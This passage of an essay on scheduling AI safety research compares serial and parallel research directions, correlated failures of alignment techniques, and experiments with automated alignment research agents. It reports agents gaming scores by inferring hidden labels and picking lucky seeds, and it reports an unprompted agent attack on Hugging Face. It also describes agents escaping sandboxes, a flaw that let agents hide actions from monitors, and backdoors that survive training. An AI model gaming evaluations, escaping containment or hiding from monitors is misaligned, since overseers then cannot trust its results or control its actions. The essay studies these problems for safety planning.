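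If AGI is 26 years away and work on all the long chunks starts now, they can be done at the same time and finished with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, they finish a year too late. In the model, that is fatal even if the field gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange. This gives safety researchers a reason to be wary of accepting somewhat faster AI progress in return for somewhat more progress on safety.

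In the model, the parallel work could start as late as year 21 and still be done in time if 180 people were available. The four long chunks occupy only four people at a time, but they have to start within the first year. A field that expects to have many more researchers and AI agents later can leave much of the parallel work to them, but it can't make up for a late start on the serial work.

Supporters of the argument mostly mean theory when they speak of serial work. They compare it to Einstein's general relativity, which they think needed somebody to spend years rethinking basic concepts, and they suspect that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to see a problem differently. At the other extreme, many people could observe an AI system's behaviour at the same time. Much current research lies in between. Interpretability, for instance, may need some serial work to find the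 best way to study a kind of model before many people can apply the method.

The toy model gives an exact date for AGI, which makes losing two years look worse than it would under realistic uncertainty. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive any time between 16 and 36 years from now. The serial work then has a 55% chance of finishing first, and bringing every date forward by two years lowers this to 45%. If losing those two years ensures that the parallel work gets done, the exchange is worthwhile as long as that work otherwise had less than about an 82% chance of being finished in time (0.45 ÷ 0.55).

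A serial problem may also take less time when several people attempt it separately. Suppose a researcher is equally likely to need any time from 15 to 35 years, for an average of 25. If four work independently and only one has to succeed, the expected time to the first solution is 19 years. Each still works at the same speed, but the field only has to wait for whoever finishes first. This doesn't help if every route to the answer takes 25 years, or if all four start from the same mistake.

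Critics have also questioned whether safety research is as serial as the model assumes. The argument's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be unusually hard to divide up. Engineering is easier to divide, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime suggests. Defenders of the model reply that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows well enough what a solution would involve. Once somebody finds the right framework, many engineers could work in parallel.

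The strength of that reply depends on what counts as success. If people need a complete theory of alignment before they build AGI, the shortage of serial time is severe. But practical methods may be good enough for systems about as capable as people, and those systems could then help align the next generation. In that case, safety research would only need to stay ahead of AI capabilities at each step, and some of the slow theoretical work could wait for better tools.

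Some alignment researchers also doubt that safety work is harder to parallelise than AI research in general. If building AGI also requires long serial work, progress on the parallel parts won't bring it much closer, and the two years lost in the toy model would have to come from progress on the serial parts. People who expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI think little serial work remains, so they have more reason to worry that safety research will take longer.

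Nobody can know in advance whether a theoretical problem will take 5, 25 or 50 years, and parallel experiments may reveal which theoretical problems matter, so it is unwise to neglect experiments in favour of theory. There is still reason to start long theoretical work early, since it takes so little from the other research directions.

### Measuring how well research parallelises

The disagreements about compute and time are partly about how much faster a direction progresses when it gets more resources. In the first section's model, a direction's speed is proportional to *c*^α, where *c* is its compute. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the speed by 2^α.

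If *n* equal directions share the budget, each gets 1/*n* of the compute and runs at *n*^(−α) times its full-budget speed. The parallel plan therefore takes *n*^α times as long to finish all *n* directions as the series plan takes to finish one. With four directions and α = 0.5, that factor is 4^0.5 = 2, so the parallel plan finishes all four in the time the series plan takes to finish two.

The table applies this to the four directions of Case A, which each take 3 months with all 100 GPUs.

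| α | Effect of doubling compute | Parallel plan finishes | Series plan's chance of a success by then | Compute used in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times as fast | Month 12 | 76% | 1,200 GPU-months |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times as fast | Month 8.5 | 51% | 850 GPU-months |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as fast | Month 6 | 51% | 600 GPU-months |
| 0.25 | 1.19 times as fast | Month 4.2 | 30% | 420 GPU-months |

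The parallel plan has a 76% chance of at least one success by the time it finishes, whatever α is. The series plan still uses about 760 GPU-months on average in every row. When α is below the first section's threshold of about 0.67, the parallel plan uses less compute and has a shorter expected wait. This is because each direction uses a small share of the cluster more efficiently than the whole cluster, which saves more compute than the series plan saves by stopping early.

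The powers that Berg and colleagues fitted to computer programs are probably too high for research, and there is very little evidence on what they should be. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) writes that hardly anyone has studied the limits to parallel research. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that repeats the first team's discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

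Trammell also doubts that a fixed α can hold at every scale. With a fixed α, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. This saturation level applies to a whole field, and better technology can raise it. For example, a good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

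Trammell identifies two causes of the ceiling in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments but can't shorten that sequence. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI agents may find this easier than people do, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this sharing, after which progress might again depend on how quickly the ceiling rises.

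He thinks that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than this ceiling has. If so, most safety groups today are probably limited by researchers and equipment too, at least across all their research directions combined. A single direction can still reach the ceiling much sooner, since it offers fewer different tasks.

Trammell studies how quickly technology would advance once machines do the research, and the ceiling applies to capability research as well. If capability research reaches its ceiling, safety researchers gain time. If safety research has the lower ceiling or the lower α, automation could leave it further behind. For example, if agents multiplied the effort in both fields by 100, capability research with an α of 0.5 would become 10 times as fast, while safety research with an α of 0.3 would become only about 4 times as fast. It therefore matters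 a great deal whether safety work parallelises worse than AI research, which remains in doubt.

To measure the effect, Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would have to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the slowdown that occurs as research advances and improvements become harder to find.

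A safety group could try something similar before it commits its budget. It could start two similar projects in one direction at the same time, one with 25 GPUs and one with 50, so that neither benefits from the other's results. If the project with 25 GPUs takes 10 weeks and the other takes 7, doubling the GPUs has raised the speed by a factor of 1.43, and α is about 0.5. One pair would give only a rough estimate, because luck and the researchers' skill also affect how long each project takes. But an α near 0.5 would be well below the threshold of 0.67, and would give the group some reason to run its four directions side by side.

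## Whether different directions fail together

Most of the calculations so far treat research directions as independent. Five independent directions with a 30% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). Now suppose all five rest on one assumption, such as that a model can't tell when people are testing it, and this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each direction independently has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each direction still has a 30% chance overall, but this common-cause failure lowers the chance of at least one success to 49% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5)). Adding more directions that rest on the same assumption can't raise the chance above 50%, because they all fail if the assumption is false.

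The loss depends on how doubtful the assumption is. In every row below, five directions share an assumption and each has a 30% chance of success overall.

| Chance that the assumption holds | Each direction's chance if it holds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 83% |
| 90% | 33% | 78% |
| 70% | 43% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

A group can recover much of the loss by basing some of its directions on a second assumption. If three directions rest on one assumption and two on an unrelated one, and each assumption holds half the time, the chance of at least one success is 69%.

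This is a reason for variety, but not for running directions in parallel. A group that tries directions one at a time can learn from a failure that the shared assumption may be false. In the 50% case, the next direction's chance of success drops from 30% to 17% after one failure and to 8% after two. If each direction takes 300 GPU-months, running all five in parallel takes 1,500. A group that tries them one at a time, and stops at the first success or after two failures, has a 42% chance of a success and uses 510 GPU-months on average. If it follows two failures with one unrelated direction that has a 30% chance of success, its overall chance rises to 59% and its average use to about 680 GPU-months.

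A shared assumption can even help when a group needs several successes. In the earlier example of a safety technique and a method of checking it, the chance that both succeed doubles from 9% to 18% if they share the assumption above. But if the assumption is false, a technique that doesn't work may pass the check.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which alignment techniques would fail together, and Dung and Mai believe it is the first dedicated attempt to do so. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add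 nothing.

They compared seven techniques. One trains a model on feedback from people, and another uses feedback from an AI system instead. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.

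The table shows whether they judged each technique vulnerable to each of seven conditions. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

| Technique | High cost of adoption | Extreme or sudden AI progress | Early deception | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Judging is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
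|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

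The first three techniques take few extra resources to adopt but share five failure modes, so a group that pursues all three is much less diversified than it looks. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failures but take far more resources, which is a problem for groups short of compute. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly makes both fail. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether the two are compatible.

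These ratings come from reasoning about the techniques, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Their discussion contradicts the table in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. Counting failure modes also ignores how likely each one is. A technique with six independent failure modes at 5% each has a 26% chance of meeting at least one, so it is safer than a technique with a single failure mode at 50%.

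Some experimental evidence suggests that different methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work in which Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together could not reliably remove it. All three correct what a model does on the prompts its trainers use, so a trigger they don't know about can probably survive all of them.

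### Whether different starting points keep ideas apart

Two experiments with AARs, the AI research agents introduced earlier, tested whether starting researchers on different ideas keeps them from failing for the same reasons.

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues put nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat responses was better, and a model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from those imperfect labels. The researchers measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

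PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using the 800 hours of work and $18,000 mentioned earlier. That difference is large, even considering that the agents worked far more hours (two people working eight-hour days for a week would total 112) and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

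Each agent in this team began with a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's examples are using interpretability tools and reweighting the training data. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. It improved more slowly and finished at almost three times the human baseline, which puts it somewhat below 0.7.

Wen and colleagues used Shannon entropy to track how varied the agents' ideas were. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training (training a model on its own predictions). If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*, the entropy in bits is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. For nine agents, the entropy is 3.17 bits if each works in a different family, 0.92 if six work in one family and three in another, and zero if all nine work in the same family. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, while the directed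 team stayed spread out.

But there was only one team of each kind. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling the agents within each team, who read each other's findings throughout. Resampling can't show how much a second team with the same instructions would have differed from the first. Identical runs in the geometry experiments described earlier sometimes ended very differently, so luck could explain part of the gap between the two teams.

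*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a later study with more repetition. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods to correct ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over several benchmarks in a way that penalises neglecting any of them. The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 39% for concealing uncertainty, 67% for jailbreaks, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a goal is measured).

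For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. Some teams started with no human idea, some shared one idea from a human researcher, and in others each of the five agents started with a different human idea. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, against 1.5 for those with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the runs. The teams with five ideas scored no better, and those with no human idea had the highest average final score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

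This weakens the April finding but doesn't refute it. The April agents had vague directions that left plenty to explore, while the August agents had complete proposals and could abandon them after a fair try. The tasks and the Claude models also differed. Still, seven teams of each kind are better evidence than one, and a manager who wants lasting variety probably has to do more than assign different starting points.

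Keeping agents apart might preserve variety but worsen their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23% to 17%. They ran each version only once, and repeated runs differed by more than this drop, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

### Different methods that depend on the same test

Ideas from different families can still share a weakness. The April agents found several quite different methods with high scores. One searched the student's internal representations for a direction that tracks truth (a PGR of 0.93), another modelled when the teacher was likely to be wrong (0.78), and a third kept only the examples whose labels fitted how the student itself represented the data (0.75). But the agents had developed all of them on the same pair of models and the same chat data.

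The researchers then tried two of the ideas on other tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker there.

Wen and colleagues also tried to transfer the method that modelled the teacher's errors to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The production model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they failed to draw those preferences out, because they tried only a simple forced choice between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the results as vanishing in production. That is fair for this method,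 but nobody reported trying the other methods there.

A flaw in the scoring can also distort the results of every direction at once. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the hidden label, and others tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. If it had missed them, several apparently independent successes could have been worthless for the same reason.

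Chen and colleagues measured how misleading a single benchmark can be. Three teams worked on jailbreaks, and each was scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. When each team's winning method was evaluated on three benchmarks that had not been used to score it, the average change was close to zero. Using several benchmarks worked much better. In the main experiment, for all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, and the methods selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method.

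The August study also had more success with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent worked on the production model directly, so its method didn't need to transfer from a small model.

Working directly on larger models takes a lot more compute. In two further runs, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents had eight GPUs each for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per run. A typical run on a small model used about 80 GPU-hours for training. A group without enough compute for the larger runs may have to develop all its directions on small models, and then they all depend on results from small models carrying over to larger ones.

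### Why researchers choose similar projects

The August agents converged on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. People converge too. On deception, the best human proposal and the best automated one shared the core idea of training the model to give the same answer when a user pushes it to lie as it gives without pressure.

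In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) explain how competition can make this worse. Society benefits from the best result no matter who finds it, but the researcher who finds it gets most of the reward, whether that is a patent or the credit for a discovery. When a researcher moves to a project less similar to a rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the researcher fails. That is good for society, but the researcher gets nothing for it and so has too little reason to move.

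Suppose two groups compete for a prize. The popular approach has a 30% chance of success. If both groups use it, they succeed or fail together and are equally likely to win, so each has a 15% chance of the prize. An unusual, independent approach has a 15% chance of success. A group that switched to it would win only 12.75% of the time, because its rival might also succeed and would then have an even chance of winning. So both groups stay with the popular approach, although a switch by one of them would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem from 30% to 40.5%. The rival's chance of the prize would rise by more than that, from 15% to 27.75%.

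Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude, from a theoretical model of two identical competitors, that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They add that simultaneous discoveries don't prove there is too much duplication, since even a good portfolio would have some overlap. Safety research may need more overlap than most fields, because independent confirmation is worth a lot when a group can't easily tell whether a method has worked. Their model gives no value to a second success, and they treat confirmation as a separate matter.

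Rewards can't fully explain why the automated researchers converged, even though they shared their code and findings on a forum. They were copies of one model and began with the same literature review, and Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to whatever method dominates that literature. A funder could make human researchers' work more varied by rewarding unusual approaches, in line with Krakovna's argument for covering neglected assumptions. For AI agents, changing the model or the reading list may be more useful.

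### When concentrating on a proven method makes sense

Convergence is sometimes justified. If one method clearly works best, most of the effort should go into improving it. Dasgupta and Maskin allow for convergence when there are increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the effort on one project more than doubles what it produces. If that advantage outweighs the benefit of diversification, society should pursue only one project.

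The August results give this view some support. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they scored. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once preference optimisation performed better. On average, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. That would fit a plan that explores first and concentrates later, though early gains are usually the easiest.

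The converging agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have been lucky. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. It also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

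Forcing the agents away from familiar methods had mixed effects. In one extra run each on sycophancy and power seeking, the agents could test only methods that a judge rated surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the method did worse in Petri, an automated audit that holds open-ended conversations with a model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41% and the audit result was much better. One run per failure is weak evidence that novelty helps, but it shows that the familiar method wasn't always the best available.

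Whether to concentrate depends mainly on how confident a group is in the assumption behind the proven method. Suppose it already has the five related directions from the start of this section and can run a sixth. The sixth could be another related direction with a 30% chance of success, or an unrelated one with a 10% chance.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Gain from another related direction | Gain from the unrelated long shot |
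|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.3 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |

The related direction is the better choice at 90%, but at 50% the long shot adds about 16 times as much, even though its chance of success is only a third as high. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

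"Proven" usually means proven on current models. Training with human feedback has long made models more helpful and less offensive, but according to Dung and Mai, it would fail if models learned to deceive early or became too capable for people to judge. A group that only needs to correct a known fault in this year's models can reasonably concentrate on proven methods, but it has much less reason to be confident that they will work on systems more capable than people.

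### How a funder could detect shared assumptions

A funder could begin with a table like Dung and Mai's, with a row for each proposal and a column for each condition that would make it fail. Applicants have a reason to leave out embarrassing conditions, so someone else should also fill in the table. The funder can then add up how much of its money depends on each assumption. When seven of ten equal grants depend on the assumption that models can't hide their reasoning, the funder loses 70% of its budget if that assumption is false.

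The entropy measure from the AAR experiments could also help, but only if projects are grouped by the assumptions they rely on. If the five directions in the opening example used five different methods, grouping them by method would give 2.32 bits, the highest possible entropy for five projects, even though they would all fail together.

The funder can also estimate dependence directly by asking reviewers for the chance that direction B succeeds, both on its own and supposing that direction A has failed. If a reviewer answers 30% both times, they think the two directions are independent. If the second answer drops to 17%, as in the 50% case above, the directions probably share an assumption, and the funder can ask the reviewer to name it. These estimates will be rough, but a large drop is still informative.

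Some shared causes of failure are easier to spot because they are practical. For example, proposals may use the same small model, dataset or benchmark. The funder could require each promising method to pass a test that its developers never saw, on a model they didn't use, before counting it as a separate success.

Testing the shared assumption may be the most valuable step. In the opening example, a group that tries the five directions one at a time until one succeeds uses about 1,000 GPU-months on average, mostly because it works through all five whenever the assumption is false. If an experiment that takes 100 GPU-months could settle whether the assumption holds, the group could run it first and continue only if the assumption is true. The group would then use about 350 GPU-months on average, with the same 49% chance of success, and could use the remaining compute for directions that don't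 need the assumption.

Some of the most important assumptions can't be tested yet. For example, no experiment today can show whether systems far more capable than people will deceive their overseers. A funder can still check whether every direction it supports depends on the same untested assumption and, if so, fund at least one that doesn't.

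## What it costs to fall behind when directions run in series

A group that pursues its research directions one at a time delays most of them, and in AI safety that delay can do harm in three ways. A result can arrive after the systems it was meant for. A finding about today's models can stop applying to their successors. And a company that holds back a model until its safety research catches up can fall behind rivals that don't. Nelson could put a price on a month's delay to an aircraft. Nobody has such a price for safety research, but a group can estimate how much each month of delay lowers its chance of finishing in time.

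### Results that arrive too late

In the first section's example, a group with 100 GPUs has four directions to try, each with a 30% chance of working and each needing 300 GPU-months. Suppose the time to act could end at any moment, with a constant risk of 2% a month, perhaps because somebody may deploy a system that people can no longer correct. The chance that it hasn't ended by month *t* is e^(−0.02*t*), which is 94% at month 3 and 79% at month 12. On average, the group has 50 months.

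In Case A, where each direction can use the whole budget, the series plan has a 30% chance of getting its first success at month 3, 21% at month 6, 14.7% at month 9 and 10.3% at month 12. Each of these counts only if there is still time to act:

0.3 × 0.942 + 0.21 × 0.887 + 0.147 × 0.835 + 0.103 × 0.787 = 0.67.

The parallel plan has all its results at month 12, so its chance of a success in time is 0.76 × 0.787 = 0.60.

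In Case B, where each direction saturates at a quarter of the budget, the series plan's results come at months 12, 24, 36 and 48:

0.3 × 0.787 + 0.21 × 0.619 + 0.147 × 0.487 + 0.103 × 0.383 = 0.48.

The parallel plan still finishes at month 12 and still has a 60% chance. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Monthly rate | Average time left | Case A, series | Case A, parallel | Case B, series | Case B, parallel |
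|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 25 years | 74% | 73% | 70% | 73% |
| 1% | 8 years | 71% | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| 2% | 4 years | 67% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 5% | 20 months | 56% | 42% | 26% | 42% |
| 10% | 10 months | 43% | 23% | 11% | 23% |

Urgency favours whichever schedule gets its first results sooner, which depends on when each direction saturates. It is a reason to try everything at once in Case B, but in Case A the series plan's lead grows as the rate rises, from 7 percentage points at 2% to 20 at 10%. If each direction saturates at 50 GPUs, running them in pairs gives a 65% chance at the 2% rate, compared with about 60% for running all four together or one at a time.

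A constant rate doesn't suit every danger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Suppose this danger is equally likely to arrive any time between month 6 and month 12. In Case A, the series plan then has a 58% chance of producing a success in time, because its first two results arrive early enough and its third has an even chance of doing so, while the parallel plan has no chance. In Case B, neither plan produces anything in time, so the group would need a smaller project.

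### How fast AI is advancing

The UK AI Security Institute in May 2026 and Anthropic in June 2026 both estimated that AI task horizons double about every four months. A task horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a 12-month research direction spans three doublings, so the models available when it ends can handle tasks eight times as long as those available when it began. Over a three-month direction, the increase is about 70%.

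The 48 months of Case B would span twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. That is too far ahead for the trend to be reliable, but a group whose fourth direction starts in three years can't know much about the models it will study.

Other forecasters expect slower progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to make AI research and development three times as fast by 2029. Domain experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8%. These forecasts predate the acceleration Amodei described in September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He runs one of the companies involved, so he can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he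 also has a commercial interest in how people see its progress.

None of these forecasts directly gives the monthly rate used in the table. Someone could accept the four-month doubling and still doubt that longer tasks bring a catastrophe much closer. The table's top row applies to a group that expects to have about 25 years. In that row, the choice of schedule changes the chance of success by at most about 3 points, so the saving in compute probably matters more than the delay.

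### Findings that go out of date

A safety result can arrive in time but be about the wrong models. Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

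If he is right about 2023, a group that postponed some experiments that year may have lost little. But some work from that period did carry over. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic's agents worked on the same idea in 2026. The general approach lasted longer than any particular result on an old model was likely to.

Methods for monitoring models may become outdated especially quickly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a policy statement of 30 November 2026, reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI also had to repair its own defences that autumn. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and the agents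 found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Some of these flaws had probably been there all along. A safeguard can get weaker without anybody changing it, because newer agents find holes that older ones missed. This is a particular problem for AI control, whose results depend on what the model can do.

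The experiments with automated researchers, described earlier, give mixed evidence on how well findings transfer from one model to another. They compared models available at about the same time, so they provide little evidence about transfer across several generations. A group could measure this by rerunning last year's methods on each new model, which should take much less compute than developing them did.

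Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of still applying after each four-month doubling. The chance that it still applies is then 85% after three months and 51% after a year. In Case A, a group working in series can start each direction on the newest model, so each finding is based on a model only three months old. The parallel group's findings all come from models a year old. If we ignore the deadline, the chance of at least one success that applies to current models is 69% in series and 49% in parallel. The parallel chance falls to 39% if the findings all become outdated together, which seems likely when they come from the same model.

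The parallel group could switch to a newer model halfway through but would have to repeat some experiments. In Case B, the schedules are equal in this respect because every direction takes a year under both.

Working in series has a disadvantage if the group needs several results at the same time. By month 12, the finding from month 3 is based on a year-old model, like those in the parallel plan. The group then has to set aside compute to update its earlier findings, which leaves less for its current direction.

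### Losing ground to rivals

Economists often model a research race as several firms looking for the same discovery, with a prize only for the first to find it. Suppose each firm pays $10 million to enter and then makes the discovery at a constant rate of 10% a year. The prize is worth $100 million, and a year's delay lowers its value by about 5%. If *n* firms enter, each can expect to win

0.1 × 100 / (0.1*n* + 0.05) million dollars.

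Firms enter as long as their expected winnings exceed the $10 million fee, so nine enter. If the discovery is worth the same $100 million to society whoever makes it, two firms would be best. The discovery takes 5 years on average with two firms and about 1.1 with nine, but the seven extra firms add $70 million in fees. After fees, the race is worth about $60 million with two firms and $5 million with nine.

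Too many firms enter because each counts the prize it might take from the others as a gain, so this kind of model predicts both wasteful duplication and research that moves too fast. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, described earlier, the number of competitors is fixed, and the waste comes from their choosing projects that are too similar.

In the model, the only downside of speed is its expense. In AI, a race could also bring dangerous systems sooner, which would raise the monthly rate in the first table. Safety research has roughly the opposite problem, because a company that publishes a good method shares the benefit with its rivals and so has too little commercial reason to pay for the work.

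How a careful company schedules its safety research affects how far it falls behind its rivals. Suppose the company promises not to train its next model until one of the four directions succeeds or it has tried them all. A rival that has made no such promise has the same chance of finishing a comparable model each month until it does, and takes 24 months on average.

| Schedule | Laboratory's average wait | Chance that the rival finishes during the wait |
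|---|---|---|
| Case A, series | 7.6 months | 26% |
| Case A, parallel | 12 months | 39% |
| Case B, series | 30.4 months | 66% |
| Case B, parallel | 12 months | 39% |

In Case B, a laboratory that works in series would probably finish after its rival. Its executives would face heavy pressure to break the promise long before the fourth direction was done. A company that wants to keep such a promise therefore has both a commercial and a safety reason to run saturated directions side by side.

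A company can also try to avoid market competition. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said Safe Superintelligence had planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling products first, which would spare it the difficult trade-offs that competition forces on other companies. But he also saw value in letting the world encounter powerful AI as it develops, and he thought the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time. A company that stays out of the market can pursue research directions one at a time without losing customers. However, its rivals' progress can still make its findings out of date, and it learns less from people using its models.

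Amodei describes a different conflict for companies that do compete. He wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract good staff and other companies copy them. This works best for the leading company, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by doing this Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, which isn't worth it if the safety practices it spreads are inadequate.

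The reply also cites Amodei's admission that a company can still influence others from second place, although less powerfully. If so, a safety-minded company that falls slightly behind loses only some of its influence, and should be more willing to wait for a safety result than if only the leader had influence.

### The case for waiting

Delay can do harm, but doing some research later also has advantages, because compute will be cheaper, AI assistance will be better and researchers will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. Toby Ord made part of this argument about risks to humanity's future in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). Long before a danger arrives, people can't see clearly what form it will take, so they may aim specific research at the wrong problem. He thought that work on a field's direction, skills and growth should come early,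 along with research that needs many steps in sequence, and that much of the work on specific problems could come later.

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt put more weight on acting early. If nobody knows when a risk will arrive, early work helps in more of the possible cases. It is also likely to be less crowded, since more people will probably work on the problem later. He argued that this might justify extra effort on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, even fairly unlikely ones, because nobody will be able to prepare for them later.

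Suppose a group that rents its GPUs has enough money for one direction, which takes three months and has a 30% chance of success. If it waits a year, the same money will pay for two such directions at once. At the 2% monthly rate, starting now gives a 28% chance of a success in time, and waiting gives 38%. Waiting is better as long as the rate is below about 4.4% a month.

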